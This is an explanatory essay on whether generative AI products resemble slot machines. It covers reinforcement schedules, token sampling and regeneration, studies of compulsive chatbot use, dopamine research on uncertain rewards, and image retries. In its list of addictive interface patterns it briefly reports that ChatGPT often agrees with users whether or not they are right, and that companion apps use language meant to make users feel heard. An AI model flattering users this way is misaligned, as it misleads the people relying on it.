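# Compulsive use of generative AI products and lessons from gambling regulation

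## How gambling machines and generative AI products work

Generative AI products produce text, images, video or computer code in response to a request, usually typed in ordinary language. The same request returns a different result almost every time, and many companies charge for each attempt in credits, which are units of prepaid or allotted use. Users and researchers have compared this with playing a slot machine. The comparison reflects a worry about compulsive use, meaning use that a person has trouble controlling and continues despite harm. Governments have long regulated gambling machines partly to limit that kind of harm, and psychologists have studied which of the machines' built-in features, called structural characteristics, change how people play. How much of this regulation and research applies to AI depends first on how the two kinds of product work.

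### One play on a gambling machine

An electronic gaming machine is a computerised slot machine, which Australians call a poker machine or pokie. *Skill-Based Electronic Gaming Machines* (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024) traces the design back to the late nineteenth century, when the first machines spun three mechanical reels and paid out if symbols matched along a single line. Most modern machines still show reels, but as pictures on a screen.

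A play begins when the player stakes money and presses a button. The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *How electronic gambling machines work* explains how the machine then determines the result. The computer takes the numbers that a random number generator has produced at that instant and finds the matching symbols on a reel map, which lists the symbols on each virtual reel in their fixed order. A pay table then gives the prize, if any, for that combination. The result is determined as soon as the player presses the button, and the spinning that follows is an animation. Some losing results are near misses, which look close to a win, and some payouts are losses disguised as wins, which are smaller than the stake but presented as a success.

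The odds of a given result can be calculated by hand. Dolphin Treasure, an older game still found in Australian venues, has four reels of 30 symbols and one of 44, which makes 35,640,000 possible results. The King symbol appears once on the first reel, twice on the second, four times on the third, five on the fourth and three on the fifth. Multiplying these counts gives 120 results that show five Kings in a row, or 1 in 297,000.

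Return to player is the share of all money staked that a machine pays back over the long run. In pubs and clubs in several Australian states, the legal minimum is 85%. At that minimum, players lose an average of 15% of every bet, including bets made with earlier winnings. A player who bets $1 every five seconds loses an average of $108 an hour, so $10 lasts a little over five minutes on average. Many players mistakenly think an 85% return means they will go home with about 85% of the money they brought.

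Sessions vary widely around such averages. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, simulated a game called Black Rhino with a $30 stake and bets of $1.50. The money lasted 13 minutes on average, but half the sessions ended in under four minutes, and a minority of long, lucky ones pulled the average up. *Return to player*, guidance from Britain's Gambling Commission, warns players not to expect the stated percentage in any one session.

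Nothing the player does changes the long-run odds. Newall and colleagues explain that betting on more lines at once changes how much the results vary but not the chance of coming out ahead. Past results don't affect the odds either on what the Gambling Commission calls random machines. The Australian Institute of Family Studies calculates that a Dolphin Treasure player would need 24.7 million spins, or 3.9 years of nonstop play, for an even chance of winning the top prize. A player who still hadn't won it by then would need another 3.9 years for another even chance. Britain also allows compensated machines, which adjust the chance of a prize based on earlier games to stay near their target payout rate.

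### Variable-ratio schedules

The usual explanation of why people keep playing at such odds comes from animal experiments. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, reported about 70,000 hours of recordings, mostly of pigeons pecking a key for food. According to a foreword to the reissued book, the work began around 1930, when B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist, was running out of the food pellets he gave rats for pressing a bar. He started rewarding only some of the presses, and the rats pressed more.

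A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, a bird might get food after every hundredth peck. Under a variable-ratio schedule, the number of pecks required changes unpredictably around an average. An interval schedule depends on time, so the bird gets food for its first peck after a certain period has passed.

Birds on variable-ratio schedules often pecked very fast, but pecking faster also earned them food more often, and the more frequent food alone might have explained their speed. Ferster and Skinner therefore wired two boxes together. Whenever the lead bird earned food on a variable-ratio schedule, the apparatus made food available for the next peck of a partner in another room. Both birds got food equally often, but only the lead bird could get more by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the lead bird averaged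 two to three pecks a second, while its partner averaged slightly less than one. The result from a second pair was less clear. Its lead bird, a late replacement with little training, slowed down when the new schedule began, and even after a restart the two birds pecked at roughly similar rates.

Popular accounts tend to leave out two other findings from the book. Pigeons stopped pecking if the average number of pecks per reward rose too high, so unpredictable rewards do not always keep an animal responding. When the food stopped for good, birds trained on variable-ratio schedules made several thousand more pecks and then quit fairly abruptly. The National Research Council's *Pathological Gambling* (1999), an American review, is right that behaviour rewarded intermittently and at random is slow to die out. But one pigeon trained on a variable-interval schedule kept going for 18,000 pecks,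 so it is hard to claim that variable-ratio schedules produce the most persistent behaviour.

Strictly speaking, ordinary slot machines use a random-ratio schedule, in which every play has the same chance of paying, rather than a variable-ratio schedule. Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, points out that in the laboratory version of a variable-ratio schedule, the chance of a reward rises with each unrewarded response because the number of responses required has a maximum. A gambler facing a machine that worked this way could count the losing plays and raise the stake when a win was nearly due. Compensated machines are closer to the laboratory version. Skinner knew the difference but generally called both schedules variable-ratio.

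### One request to a generative AI product

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which produce a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) describes the central step, in which the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. In the following step, called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens are drawn. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, halving the temperature changes them to about 94% and 6%, and doubling it changes them to about 67% and 33%.

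Small chances of a different word add up over a whole reply. If the most likely token has a 95% chance at each of 200 steps, the chance that the model picks it every time is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. An early difference also changes the probabilities of every later token, so two replies to the same prompt can reach different conclusions.

Many image generators get their variety from the noise they start from. They begin with a grid of random noise and remove it in stages, steering each stage towards the prompt, so different starting noise leads to a different picture. Some newer generators build the picture piece by piece through sampling, much as a language model builds a sentence.

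Generative AI products make it easy to generate another output. Most chatbots have a regenerate button that produces another reply to the same prompt, and many let the user page back through earlier replies. Some occasionally show two alternatives side by side so the user can choose the better one. Image products often return a set of pictures, commonly four. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of being good enough for the user to accept, about 59% of sets of four will contain at least one acceptable picture.

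Mechanically, regenerating from an unchanged prompt is very close to playing a random machine. Bertina and Shakeri note that the underlying model is stateless, meaning it processes each call separately and retains nothing from the last one unless the product feeds earlier text or stored notes back in. Ten bad pictures do not make the eleventh more likely to be good. If each attempt has a one in five chance of success, a user needs five attempts on average, and after twenty failures still needs five more on average.

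The resemblance weakens when the user changes the prompt, because a better prompt can raise the hit rate, whereas a gambler can't improve the odds on an ordinary machine. If the user replies with a complaint, the complaint and the failed attempt both become part of the next prompt, which can improve or worsen the next output. AI products also have no pay table, so the user decides what counts as a win. A demanding illustrator will have a lower hit rate than someone who wants any picture of a dog.

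Coding agents make many calls to the model for a single request. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the files, writes a change, runs the tests, passes any error messages back to the model and tries again, sometimes for hours. The model's output is sampled at each call, so one run may succeed at a task where another fails. But the agent does much of the retrying that a chatbot user does by hand. For the programmer, the whole run is one attempt, and it takes far longer than a five-second spin on a gambling machine.

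### Heavy use and compulsive use

A programmer who keeps agents running all day and a novelist who regenerates a paragraph thirty times are both heavy users, but heavy use alone does not show that either is a compulsive user.

Psychologists disagree about which behaviours count as addictions. Griffiths, in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, counts any behaviour that has six components. The activity dominates the person's life and thoughts (salience) and changes their mood (mood modification). They need more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It brings them into conflict with other people or with themselves, and they relapse after a period of control. Researchers have used this list to write short questionnaires about addiction to exercise, shopping, work, video games and social networks.

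But salience and tolerance also describe enthusiasm. Someone learning the violin may think about it constantly and practise for longer and longer. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* bases the conclusion in its title on two widely used social media questionnaires. If the same is true of AI, a questionnaire that swaps "AI" into the old questions will class some keen users as addicts.

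The World Health Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the criteria for gaming disorder, which covers video games, in its classification of diseases, ICD-11: impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other interests and daily activities, and continued or increased gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair the person's family, social, work or other life, and must normally have lasted at least 12 months. WHO adds that the disorder seems to affect only a small proportion of players. The criteria for gambling disorder, reproduced in *Gambling disorder* from the French medical catalogue CISMeF, are nearly the same. WHO wrote neither set of criteria with AI in mind, but they suit AI better than a count of hours or prompts does, because a person can use a chatbot all day at work and meet none of them.

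### Three separate claims

People who call AI products slot machines are often claiming that the products share features with gambling machines, that these features make people use the products more, and that the extra use harms them. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

Anyone who knows how gambling machines and generative AI products work can largely tell, without studying users, whether they share features. For example, an unchanged prompt has the same chance of success on every attempt because of how sampling works.

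Counting prompts cannot show whether a feature causes people to use a product more. A user who gets an acceptable result once in ten attempts makes ten attempts per result on average, while a user who gets one half the time makes two. The first user may prompt more only because the product is bad at that user's task. To test whether unpredictability itself keeps people prompting, researchers would have to vary it while holding the quality of the results constant, much as Ferster and Skinner gave two pigeons the same amount of food under different rules.

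Skinner's views give little support for inferring harm from the reinforcement schedule alone. Knapp reports that Skinner saw the same schedule in hunting, fishing, scientific research and composing, and credited it with his own devotion to research and writing. He still thought gambling was wrong because it ties people to "repetitious, stultifying behavior" and because winning doesn't depend on doing anything useful. Much AI use would be acceptable by that standard, since a user who regenerates an image eight times may end up with the image they needed.

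Evidence of harm has to show that people lost sleep, spent more than they could afford, or neglected work or relationships, and that the use came before the harm. Someone with insomnia may open a chatbot at three in the morning because they cannot sleep. If a single survey finds poor sleep among heavy users, researchers cannot tell from it which of them already slept badly and which ones the chatbot kept awake.

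## What is known about compulsive use of AI

Nearly everything known about compulsive use of AI comes from people describing their own use of chatbots in online posts or questionnaires. Some of them clearly struggle to stop and believe their use has harmed them. It is much harder to say how many such people there are, or whether chatbots caused their problems.

### Accounts posted on Reddit

The most detailed accounts come from Reddit, a website of discussion forums. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They searched Google for words such as "chatbot", "addiction" and "hooked" to find suitable forums, which covered AI, addiction or general advice. They then used software to rank the posts by relevance and screened the top results by hand,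 which left 794 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and April 2025. They analysed 334 of these, from 14 forums.

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The researchers coded symptoms mostly by Griffiths' six components of addiction and calculated their percentages out of those 197 entries.

| Symptom | Meaning | Entries | Share of the 197 | Share of all 334 |
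|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Chatbot use dominates thoughts and behaviour | 109 | 55.3% | 32.6% |
| Conflict | Use interferes with other tasks and normal functioning | 63 | 32.0% | 18.9% |
| Emotional dysregulation | Difficulty managing feelings | 47 | 23.9% | 14.1% |
| Relapse | Inability to cut down voluntarily | 45 | 22.8% | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal | Bad feelings when unable to use the chatbot | 38 | 19.3% | 11.4% |
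| Mood modification | Use brings a thrill or changes mood | 28 | 14.2% | 8.4% |

Some of the accounts are distressing. One person kept deleting a chatbot app and downloading it again, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Another spent entire days writing prompts and reading the resulting stories, and neglected schoolwork. In two entries, people who were trying to cut down mentioned dreams about using a chatbot.

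Shen and colleagues sorted 224 of the entries into three types. In 125, people had become immersed in fictional worlds and characters they created with the chatbot (Escapist Roleplay). In 86, people had become attached to the chatbot as if it were a real friend, partner or relative (Pseudosocial Companion). In 13, people kept asking it questions to the point of neglecting their health or responsibilities (Epistemic Rabbit Hole). Sexual content came up in 23 posts and was not strongly linked to any one type.

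None of the three types looks much like a person regenerating an image over and over in the hope of a better one. But the study could easily have missed such people, because its search terms were about chatbots and language models. The researchers say all three types share the "AI Genie" phenomenon, meaning that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. If they are right, part of the appeal is close to the opposite of a slot machine's, since most plays on a slot machine lose.

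The researchers did not find tolerance in its usual sense of needing more and more time. Some people did mention spending more time, but more noticeably, they used chatbots in more ways, such as opening several conversations at once or beginning to ask for emotional support as well as information. Shen and colleagues suggest that this broadening may itself be a form of tolerance. That seems a risky change to the definition, because people also find more uses for a tool that works well.

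Posts like these cannot show how common compulsive use is. The study collected posts from people who called their use addictive, so it would miss someone who chats all day and sees no problem. It also excluded posts from deleted accounts and took at most three top-ranked comments per post, which favours popular opinions. An entry that doesn't mention withdrawal may still come from someone who had it. Nobody interviewed the posters or checked whether they would meet a clinical definition.

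The posts also can't show whether the compulsive use or the posters' other problems came first. Loneliness came up in 23 of the companion entries, and 22 of the roleplay entries mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One poster had struggled with this for a long time before a companion app made it far more intense. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame. Many posters believe this too, but their belief is evidence of how the products feel to them, and it would take an experiment to test whether design contributes to compulsive use.

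### A four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the larger experiments. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, which produced over 300,000 messages. They randomly gave each person one of three versions: text, a neutral voice, or an "engaging" voice with more expressive speech and more emotionally responsive replies. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a set personal topic each day (such as what they were grateful for), a set impersonal topic, or whatever they liked.

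The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which the researchers define as excessive and compulsive use with negative consequences. In a revised version of the paper, they report no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small differences. Voice users seemed slightly less dependent than text users. But that analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which depended partly on the type of chatbot they were assigned. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.35. At six minutes a day, the adjusted analysis therefore compares unusually keen text users with ordinary users of the engaging voice. This undoes some of the balance that random assignment creates, so the later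 result of no effect is the better guide to how the chatbots affected people.

The trial compared kinds of ChatGPT use with each other and had no group that went without it, so that result doesn't prove that chatbots are harmless. Participants also used it little, averaging 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas people on Reddit describe losing whole days. Participants using the engaging voice spent about 40% more time with ChatGPT than those using text, although spoken exchanges may simply take longer.

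At the end of a month-long study, people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels, but they were small. The regression coefficient for daily time on ChatGPT was 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use.

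This second finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues randomised the version and the topic, but participants decided how long to chat beyond the first five minutes. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week, and who then became lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. To find out whether extra use causes the harm, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot much more than others, or to stop.

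### A one-year follow-up

A month may also be too short for a compulsive habit to form. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of people who had taken part in a five-week American experiment in the summer of 2024. One group had used an assigned chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles. The other group had used the internet and AI as usual. Of the 149 people who finished the experiment, 114 answered the follow-up survey in August 2025.

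The survey included ten statements about problematic use, such as "I hide the extent of my AI conversational agent usage". People rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each person's score was the average of their ratings. Scores were generally low, with a mean of 1.62, and 78.1% of people scored below 2. Seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of 3, and nobody reached 4.

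The five weeks of assigned emotional use had no detectable effect a year later. People who had done it scored 1.68 on average and the others scored 1.52, a difference that chance could easily explain. This evidence is useful because the original experiment, unlike the ChatGPT trial, had a group that carried on as normal. But with only 114 people, the comparison could well have missed any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread).

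People's reasons for using AI predicted their later scores on problematic use. At the end of the 2024 experiment, participants rated how much they used AI for escape, company, entertainment and practical help. Those whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher scored 0.37 points higher on problematic use a year later. The equivalent figures were 0.33 for company, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical help, but the sample was too small to show that these really differ. Participants who reported any escape motive scored about half a point higher than those who reported none.

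Problematic use was more strongly correlated with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used AI (0.44). One of the ten statements measuring problematic use is about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so the measures of emotional and problematic use partly overlap. The researchers repeated their main analysis of emotional use without that statement and found the same pattern.

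Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only in 2025, so the study is weaker evidence that motives predict later problems than it first appears. Some participants may already have had a problem in 2024, and their strong motives may have been part of it. The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so those who remained were probably at lower risk than the original group. Older age was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted higher scores. Loneliness in 2024 had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but loneliness measured at the same time as problematic use was correlated with it (0.29). The two may develop together, or one may lead to the other within the year.

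Mental health in the group got worse over the period. Twenty-five people reported a condition in 2025 that they had not reported in 2024, while only two did the reverse. However, neither problematic AI use nor amount of use was associated with having a condition at the follow-up.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

People who say they depend on AI may not mean that they have lost control of their use. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Some came through a newsletter for interns and others through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Seventy-four, about a quarter, agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

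The survey also included statements from several published scales of AI dependence, and the same 74 people mostly disagreed with them. The median answer to "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" was 1 out of 4, the lowest possible, both among those who called themselves dependent and among everyone else. The median was also 1 in both groups for having tried and failed to cut down, losing sleep and damaged relationships.

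Many of those who reported dependence said they turned to a chatbot first for almost any task. As a group, they typically used one several times a day, compared with several times a week among the others, but their individual sessions were not longer. Some handed schoolwork or decisions over to AI. A programmer who had moved from writing code to reviewing it noticed that their coding skills were getting weaker, and a student relied completely on AI to pass a maths class. Others had begun to doubt that they could manage without it. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship-related reasons, such as talking to favourite characters.

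Losing a skill can be harmful, and some of these people were worried about it, but it is a different problem from being unable to stop using AI. The questionnaire illustrated dependent behaviour with the example of people who depend on glasses to see, so that participants would not assume dependence was always bad. A headline saying that a quarter of young adult users are "dependent on AI" would be accurate in one sense but would badly mislead most readers.

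### How questionnaires count absorption

As part of a measure of problematic use, both surveys included the statement "I become fully absorbed" when using AI. Milton and colleagues found a median answer of 3 out of 4 among people who called themselves dependent and 1 among the rest. However, the people who called themselves dependent typically denied any trouble controlling their use.

Suh and colleagues had added the statement to nine taken from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, an existing questionnaire. The published average total was 16.2 with the statement and 13.8 without it, so the average answer to it was 2.4, compared with 1.53 for the other nine. People were thus much more willing to report absorption than most of the other supposed symptoms. This is not surprising, since someone writing a difficult report with a chatbot's help may be fully absorbed and glad of it. Removing the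 statement did not change which motives predicted higher scores.

Because the score is an average of the answers, it can also be low for someone whose AI use is harming them. Five of the ten statements describe thinking about AI, opening it without meaning to, spending more and more time on it, becoming absorbed in it and using it to relieve anxiety. The other five describe lost interests, procrastination, continuing despite problems, lost sleep and hiding one's use. Someone who strongly agreed with the first five and strongly disagreed with the rest would score 3, the midpoint, without reporting any of the more obvious harms. Someone who strongly agreed that they lost sleep and that they spent too much time on AI despite problems, but strongly disagreed with the other eight statements, would score 1.8. The second person would rank well below the first, although their behaviour is much closer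 to what is usually meant by compulsive use.

Many other scales have similar weaknesses. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers adapted their measures of AI dependence from scales for social media, smartphones or the internet, or wrote their own. Some of the new scales may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which uses a dependence scale to study social anxiety, warns that a score is not automatically evidence of addiction or harm. Statements such as "I progressively spend more time with AI conversational agents" may call for the same caution, given the earlier finding that salience and tolerance are poor signs of problematic social media use.

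### The dispute over whether AI addiction exists

Some psychologists think researchers should stop talking about AI addiction until they have better evidence. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that studies of "ChatGPT addiction" have not shown enough people suffering negative consequences or being unable to function normally. They think heavy use should not count as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress and harm.

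Shen and colleagues reply to this criticism. They accept that it is wrong to turn everyday behaviour into an illness, but say that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. They offer the Reddit posts as concrete examples of the harm the critics had not found, and conclude that AI chatbot addiction is a distinct behavioural phenomenon.

The posts answer part of the criticism because they include reports of people neglecting their work or failing to cut down. But they don't establish a distinct disorder. Of the 334 entries, 63 described conflict with other parts of life, and the researchers could not check whether the conflict was severe or lasting enough to meet criteria like WHO's for gaming disorder. And a person who uses a chatbot to escape from loneliness or depression may need help mainly with those problems, even if their chatbot use is out of control.

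A newer review, by the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, reaches a similar conclusion to the critics. The team examined 12 original studies of people's relationships with robots and chatbots (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). The studies showed that people can form meaningful bonds with these machines, but not that the bonds amount to a behavioural addiction, or even to attachment in the strict psychological sense, which involves seeking closeness, turning to the other for comfort, exploring the world from a secure base and feeling distress at separation.

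One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Ninety percent reported loneliness, and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures could mean that using the chatbot helps lonely people, keeps them lonely, or helps some and keeps others lonely. Under the review's definition, such use is problematic only if the person loses control of it, lets it crowd out other priorities or carries on despite real harm.

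The review has weaknesses too. Its original search records did not survive, so the team had to recheck its sources, and Dolan describes the resulting set as non-exhaustive. It also includes robots and older scripted chatbots, so only some of the evidence concerns products like ChatGPT. It covers work published or posted up to 2025, so the Reddit study and the one-year follow-up, which come closest to countering its main conclusion, came too late to be included. Those two studies add reports of impaired control and harm, but neither includes a clinical assessment, so the conclusion probably still stands.

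Researchers who write about AI addiction often mean different things by it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines it as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, and another that emphasises a feeling of "incompleteness" when AI is unavailable. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* treats chatbots as a possible setting for behavioural addiction, but notes that research on psychiatric outcomes is limited.

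Another approach is to look for people whose desire for something grows while their enjoyment of it falls. According to *When the market asks no price*, Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23.4% of participants in an experiment with AI. The finding deserves follow-up because the pattern would help distinguish compulsion from enthusiasm. But the figure is not an estimate of how many participants were addicted, since wanting can rise slightly and liking fall slightly without the person losing control or being harmed.

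### How common compulsive use is

There appears to be no representative estimate of how many people use AI compulsively. A good estimate would need a sample that reflects the population and questions about both loss of control and harm. The available percentages come from volunteers and measure different things.

| Source | People studied | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milton and colleagues | 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25 | Agreed that they were dependent on chatbots | 25.5% |
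| Kirk and colleagues, as reported in *When the market asks no price* | Participants in an experiment | Wanted AI more while liking it less | 23.4% |
| Suh and colleagues | 114 US adults from an earlier AI experiment | Averaged above the midpoint on problematic use | 6.1% |

Gambling research is far ahead of AI research in measuring how common the problem is. WHO estimates that 1.2% of the world's adults have a gambling disorder. The National Research Council's 1999 review estimated that about 0.9% of American adults had pathological gambling, an older name for the diagnosis, in a given year. Such estimates draw on population surveys, with questions based on diagnostic criteria or harm from gambling.

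The figures of 6.1% for AI and 1.2% for gambling don't show that AI is five times as addictive. The midpoint of a questionnaire is not a diagnostic threshold, and the 6.1% represents only seven of 114 people. Even if the 114 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 3% and 12%. The gambling figures also include the many adults who never gamble, whereas the AI figure comes from people who had already joined a study about AI. A fairer comparison would be with the rate of gambling disorder among regular users of gambling machines, which is well above the rate among all adults.

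Compulsive AI use could be less or more common than gambling disorder. Its rate could also differ greatly between products, and a single figure for "AI" would hide this. The surveys and trials so far concern chatbots, so they provide almost no evidence about people who spend credits on one image after another or keep sending a coding agent back to try again.

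## Unpredictable results and the urge to try again

AI products are often compared to slot machines because their results are unpredictable. Someone who regenerates an image until a good one appears is rewarded after an unpredictable number of attempts, a pattern called a variable-ratio schedule. But the person may keep trying simply because they still need the image, rather than because the results are unpredictable.

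### Shen and Yoon's four patterns

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, who later worked together on the Reddit study, made this argument in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (April 2025). They inspected the interfaces of eight popular chatbots: Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, summarises the four patterns that they considered potentially addictive:

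- Non-deterministic responses. Users cannot tell in advance whether they will be happy with the next reply.
- Immediate and visual presentation of responses. Five of the eight chatbots show a reply word by word and two fade it in, which Shen and Yoon compare to the graphics on a slot machine.
- Notifications. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI can start a conversation and email the user about it, and the user may take this as a sign that the chatbot cares.
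- Empathetic and agreeable responses. ChatGPT often agrees with users whether or not they are right, and Replika uses language that makes them feel heard.

Only the first pattern concerns unpredictability. Shen and Yoon connect it to research on "reward uncertainty", which suggests that uncertain rewards increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning and motivation. They infer that unpredictable replies would have a similar effect, but they did not measure dopamine in chatbot users or test whether people use an unpredictable chatbot for longer than a predictable one. Iyer lists two design recommendations, an easy way to turn off notifications and information in companion apps explaining that the chatbot is not human, but neither would make replies more predictable.

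### What the dopamine research found

Much of the research on reward uncertainty goes back to Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003), in *Discrete Coding of Reward Probability and Uncertainty by Dopamine Neurons*. They recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in two macaque monkeys. According to *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, a later paper from the same laboratory, the monkeys saw one of five pictures on a screen, each signalling a different chance (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) of getting a drop of fruit juice two seconds later. They made no choices and could not affect the result.

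The neurons fired a quick burst when the picture appeared, and the burst was stronger when juice was more likely. Their activity also rose gradually during the wait, and this rise was greatest when the chance of juice was 50%. This gradual rise follows the uncertainty of the reward, which can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a reward. The uncertainty is zero when the result is certain and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

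This finding doesn't show that uncertainty makes an animal try harder or for longer, because the monkeys didn't have to do anything to get the juice. They licked in anticipation of it, but their licking increased with the probability of juice, not with its uncertainty.

Researchers also disagree about what the gradual rise means. Many think dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* argues that the rise could come from averaging these errors over many trials. Dopamine neurons can raise their firing rate after a better result than expected more than they can lower it after a worse one, so the errors don't cancel out in the average, and what remains could look like a response to uncertainty. In *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*,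 Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2005) replied with further evidence for their original interpretation.

Studies of behaviour give Shen and Yoon better support. The review *What motivates gambling behavior?* reports that mammals and birds respond more vigorously to signals of uncertain rewards, and tend to prefer an uncertain source of food to a certain one, sometimes even when it gives them less food. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the three fallacies of dopamine* adds some evidence from people with gambling disorder. When they played a card game, dopamine release was highest in those who chose the better decks at an intermediate rate. Unpredictability alone could therefore plausibly make AI users want to try again. But none of these studies involved AI, so they cannot show how strong that effect is, or whether it matters much compared with the user's wish for a good result.

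### How many tries a user needs

A user's hit rate is the chance that a single output is good enough to accept. Suppose it is p on every try and the tries are independent. The user always makes a first try, needs a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/p, which is the average number of tries. At a hit rate of 0.3, the user needs 3.3 tries on average and has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

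| Hit rate (p) | Average tries (1/p) | Chance that the first five tries all fail | Uncertainty of each try, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 17% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.001% | 0.09 |

The outcome of each try is equally uncertain at hit rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but a user with a hit rate of 0.1 needs about nine times as many tries to get an acceptable result. The number of tries is therefore poor evidence of an urge to try again. Better evidence would be that people keep generating after they have a result they would accept. If uncertainty causes the urge, these extra tries should be most common at hit rates near 0.5 and rarer at 0.1 and 0.9. There appears to be no published test of this prediction.

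A better product can also be more like a slot machine by one measure and less like one by another. Raising the hit rate, p, from 0.1 to 0.5 makes each try more uncertain, because p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.25. But an average search takes 1/p tries, so its total uncertainty is 1 − p, which falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

### The "gambler's burden"

Real prompts differ in how often they produce a good result. In *Naïve PAINE*, Kim, Thai and colleagues (2026) compare using an image generator to playing the slots in a casino, and call the need to generate repeatedly a "gambler's burden". They generated 20 images for each of 50 prompts on several image models, then scored the images with PickScore, a program that predicts which images people will prefer.

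The average score depended heavily on the prompt. The random noise from which each image started determined whether its score fell near the top or the bottom of that prompt's range. How well an image scored from given noise with one prompt barely predicted how well the same noise would do with another, so a user could not save a set of lucky starting points and reuse them.

Users need more tries on average when some prompts are harder than others, even if the average hit rate stays the same. Suppose half of a user's prompts have a hit rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the user now needs an average of six tries per prompt instead of 3.3, and 31% of prompts fail five times in a row instead of 17%. After five failures, there is a 95% chance that the prompt is one of the hard ones, and the user can expect to need nearly ten more tries.

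A run of bad images suggests that the prompt is hard for the model, whereas a losing streak on an ordinary slot machine gives the player no useful information. It usually makes more sense to rewrite the prompt or give up on it than to keep pressing regenerate in the mistaken belief that a good image must be due.

Kim and colleagues built a program to reduce the burden of repeated attempts. It takes the prompt and many random starting noises, predicts how well each resulting image would score, and passes only the most promising noises to the image model, which is like skipping most of the losing spins on a slot machine. It can also estimate how well the model will handle a prompt before generating any images, much as a slot machine could display its odds before a spin.

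The paper is about images and computing costs. Kim and colleagues use "burden" to mean the time and resources that users spend on extra attempts. They did not study whether anyone had trouble stopping. PickScore also predicts what people in general will like, not whether an image suits a particular user's purpose.

People can differ a lot in how they judge AI-generated images. For *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) generated 1,296 images from 144 prompts, changing only the random starting point between images with the same prompt. Two annotators marked enough images as much better or worse than the rest for the difference to be statistically significant, although Liu and Chilton had expected no real difference in quality. They advised users to try several generations. The annotators agreed only slightly on which images were much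 better or worse.

### Lucky and unlucky images

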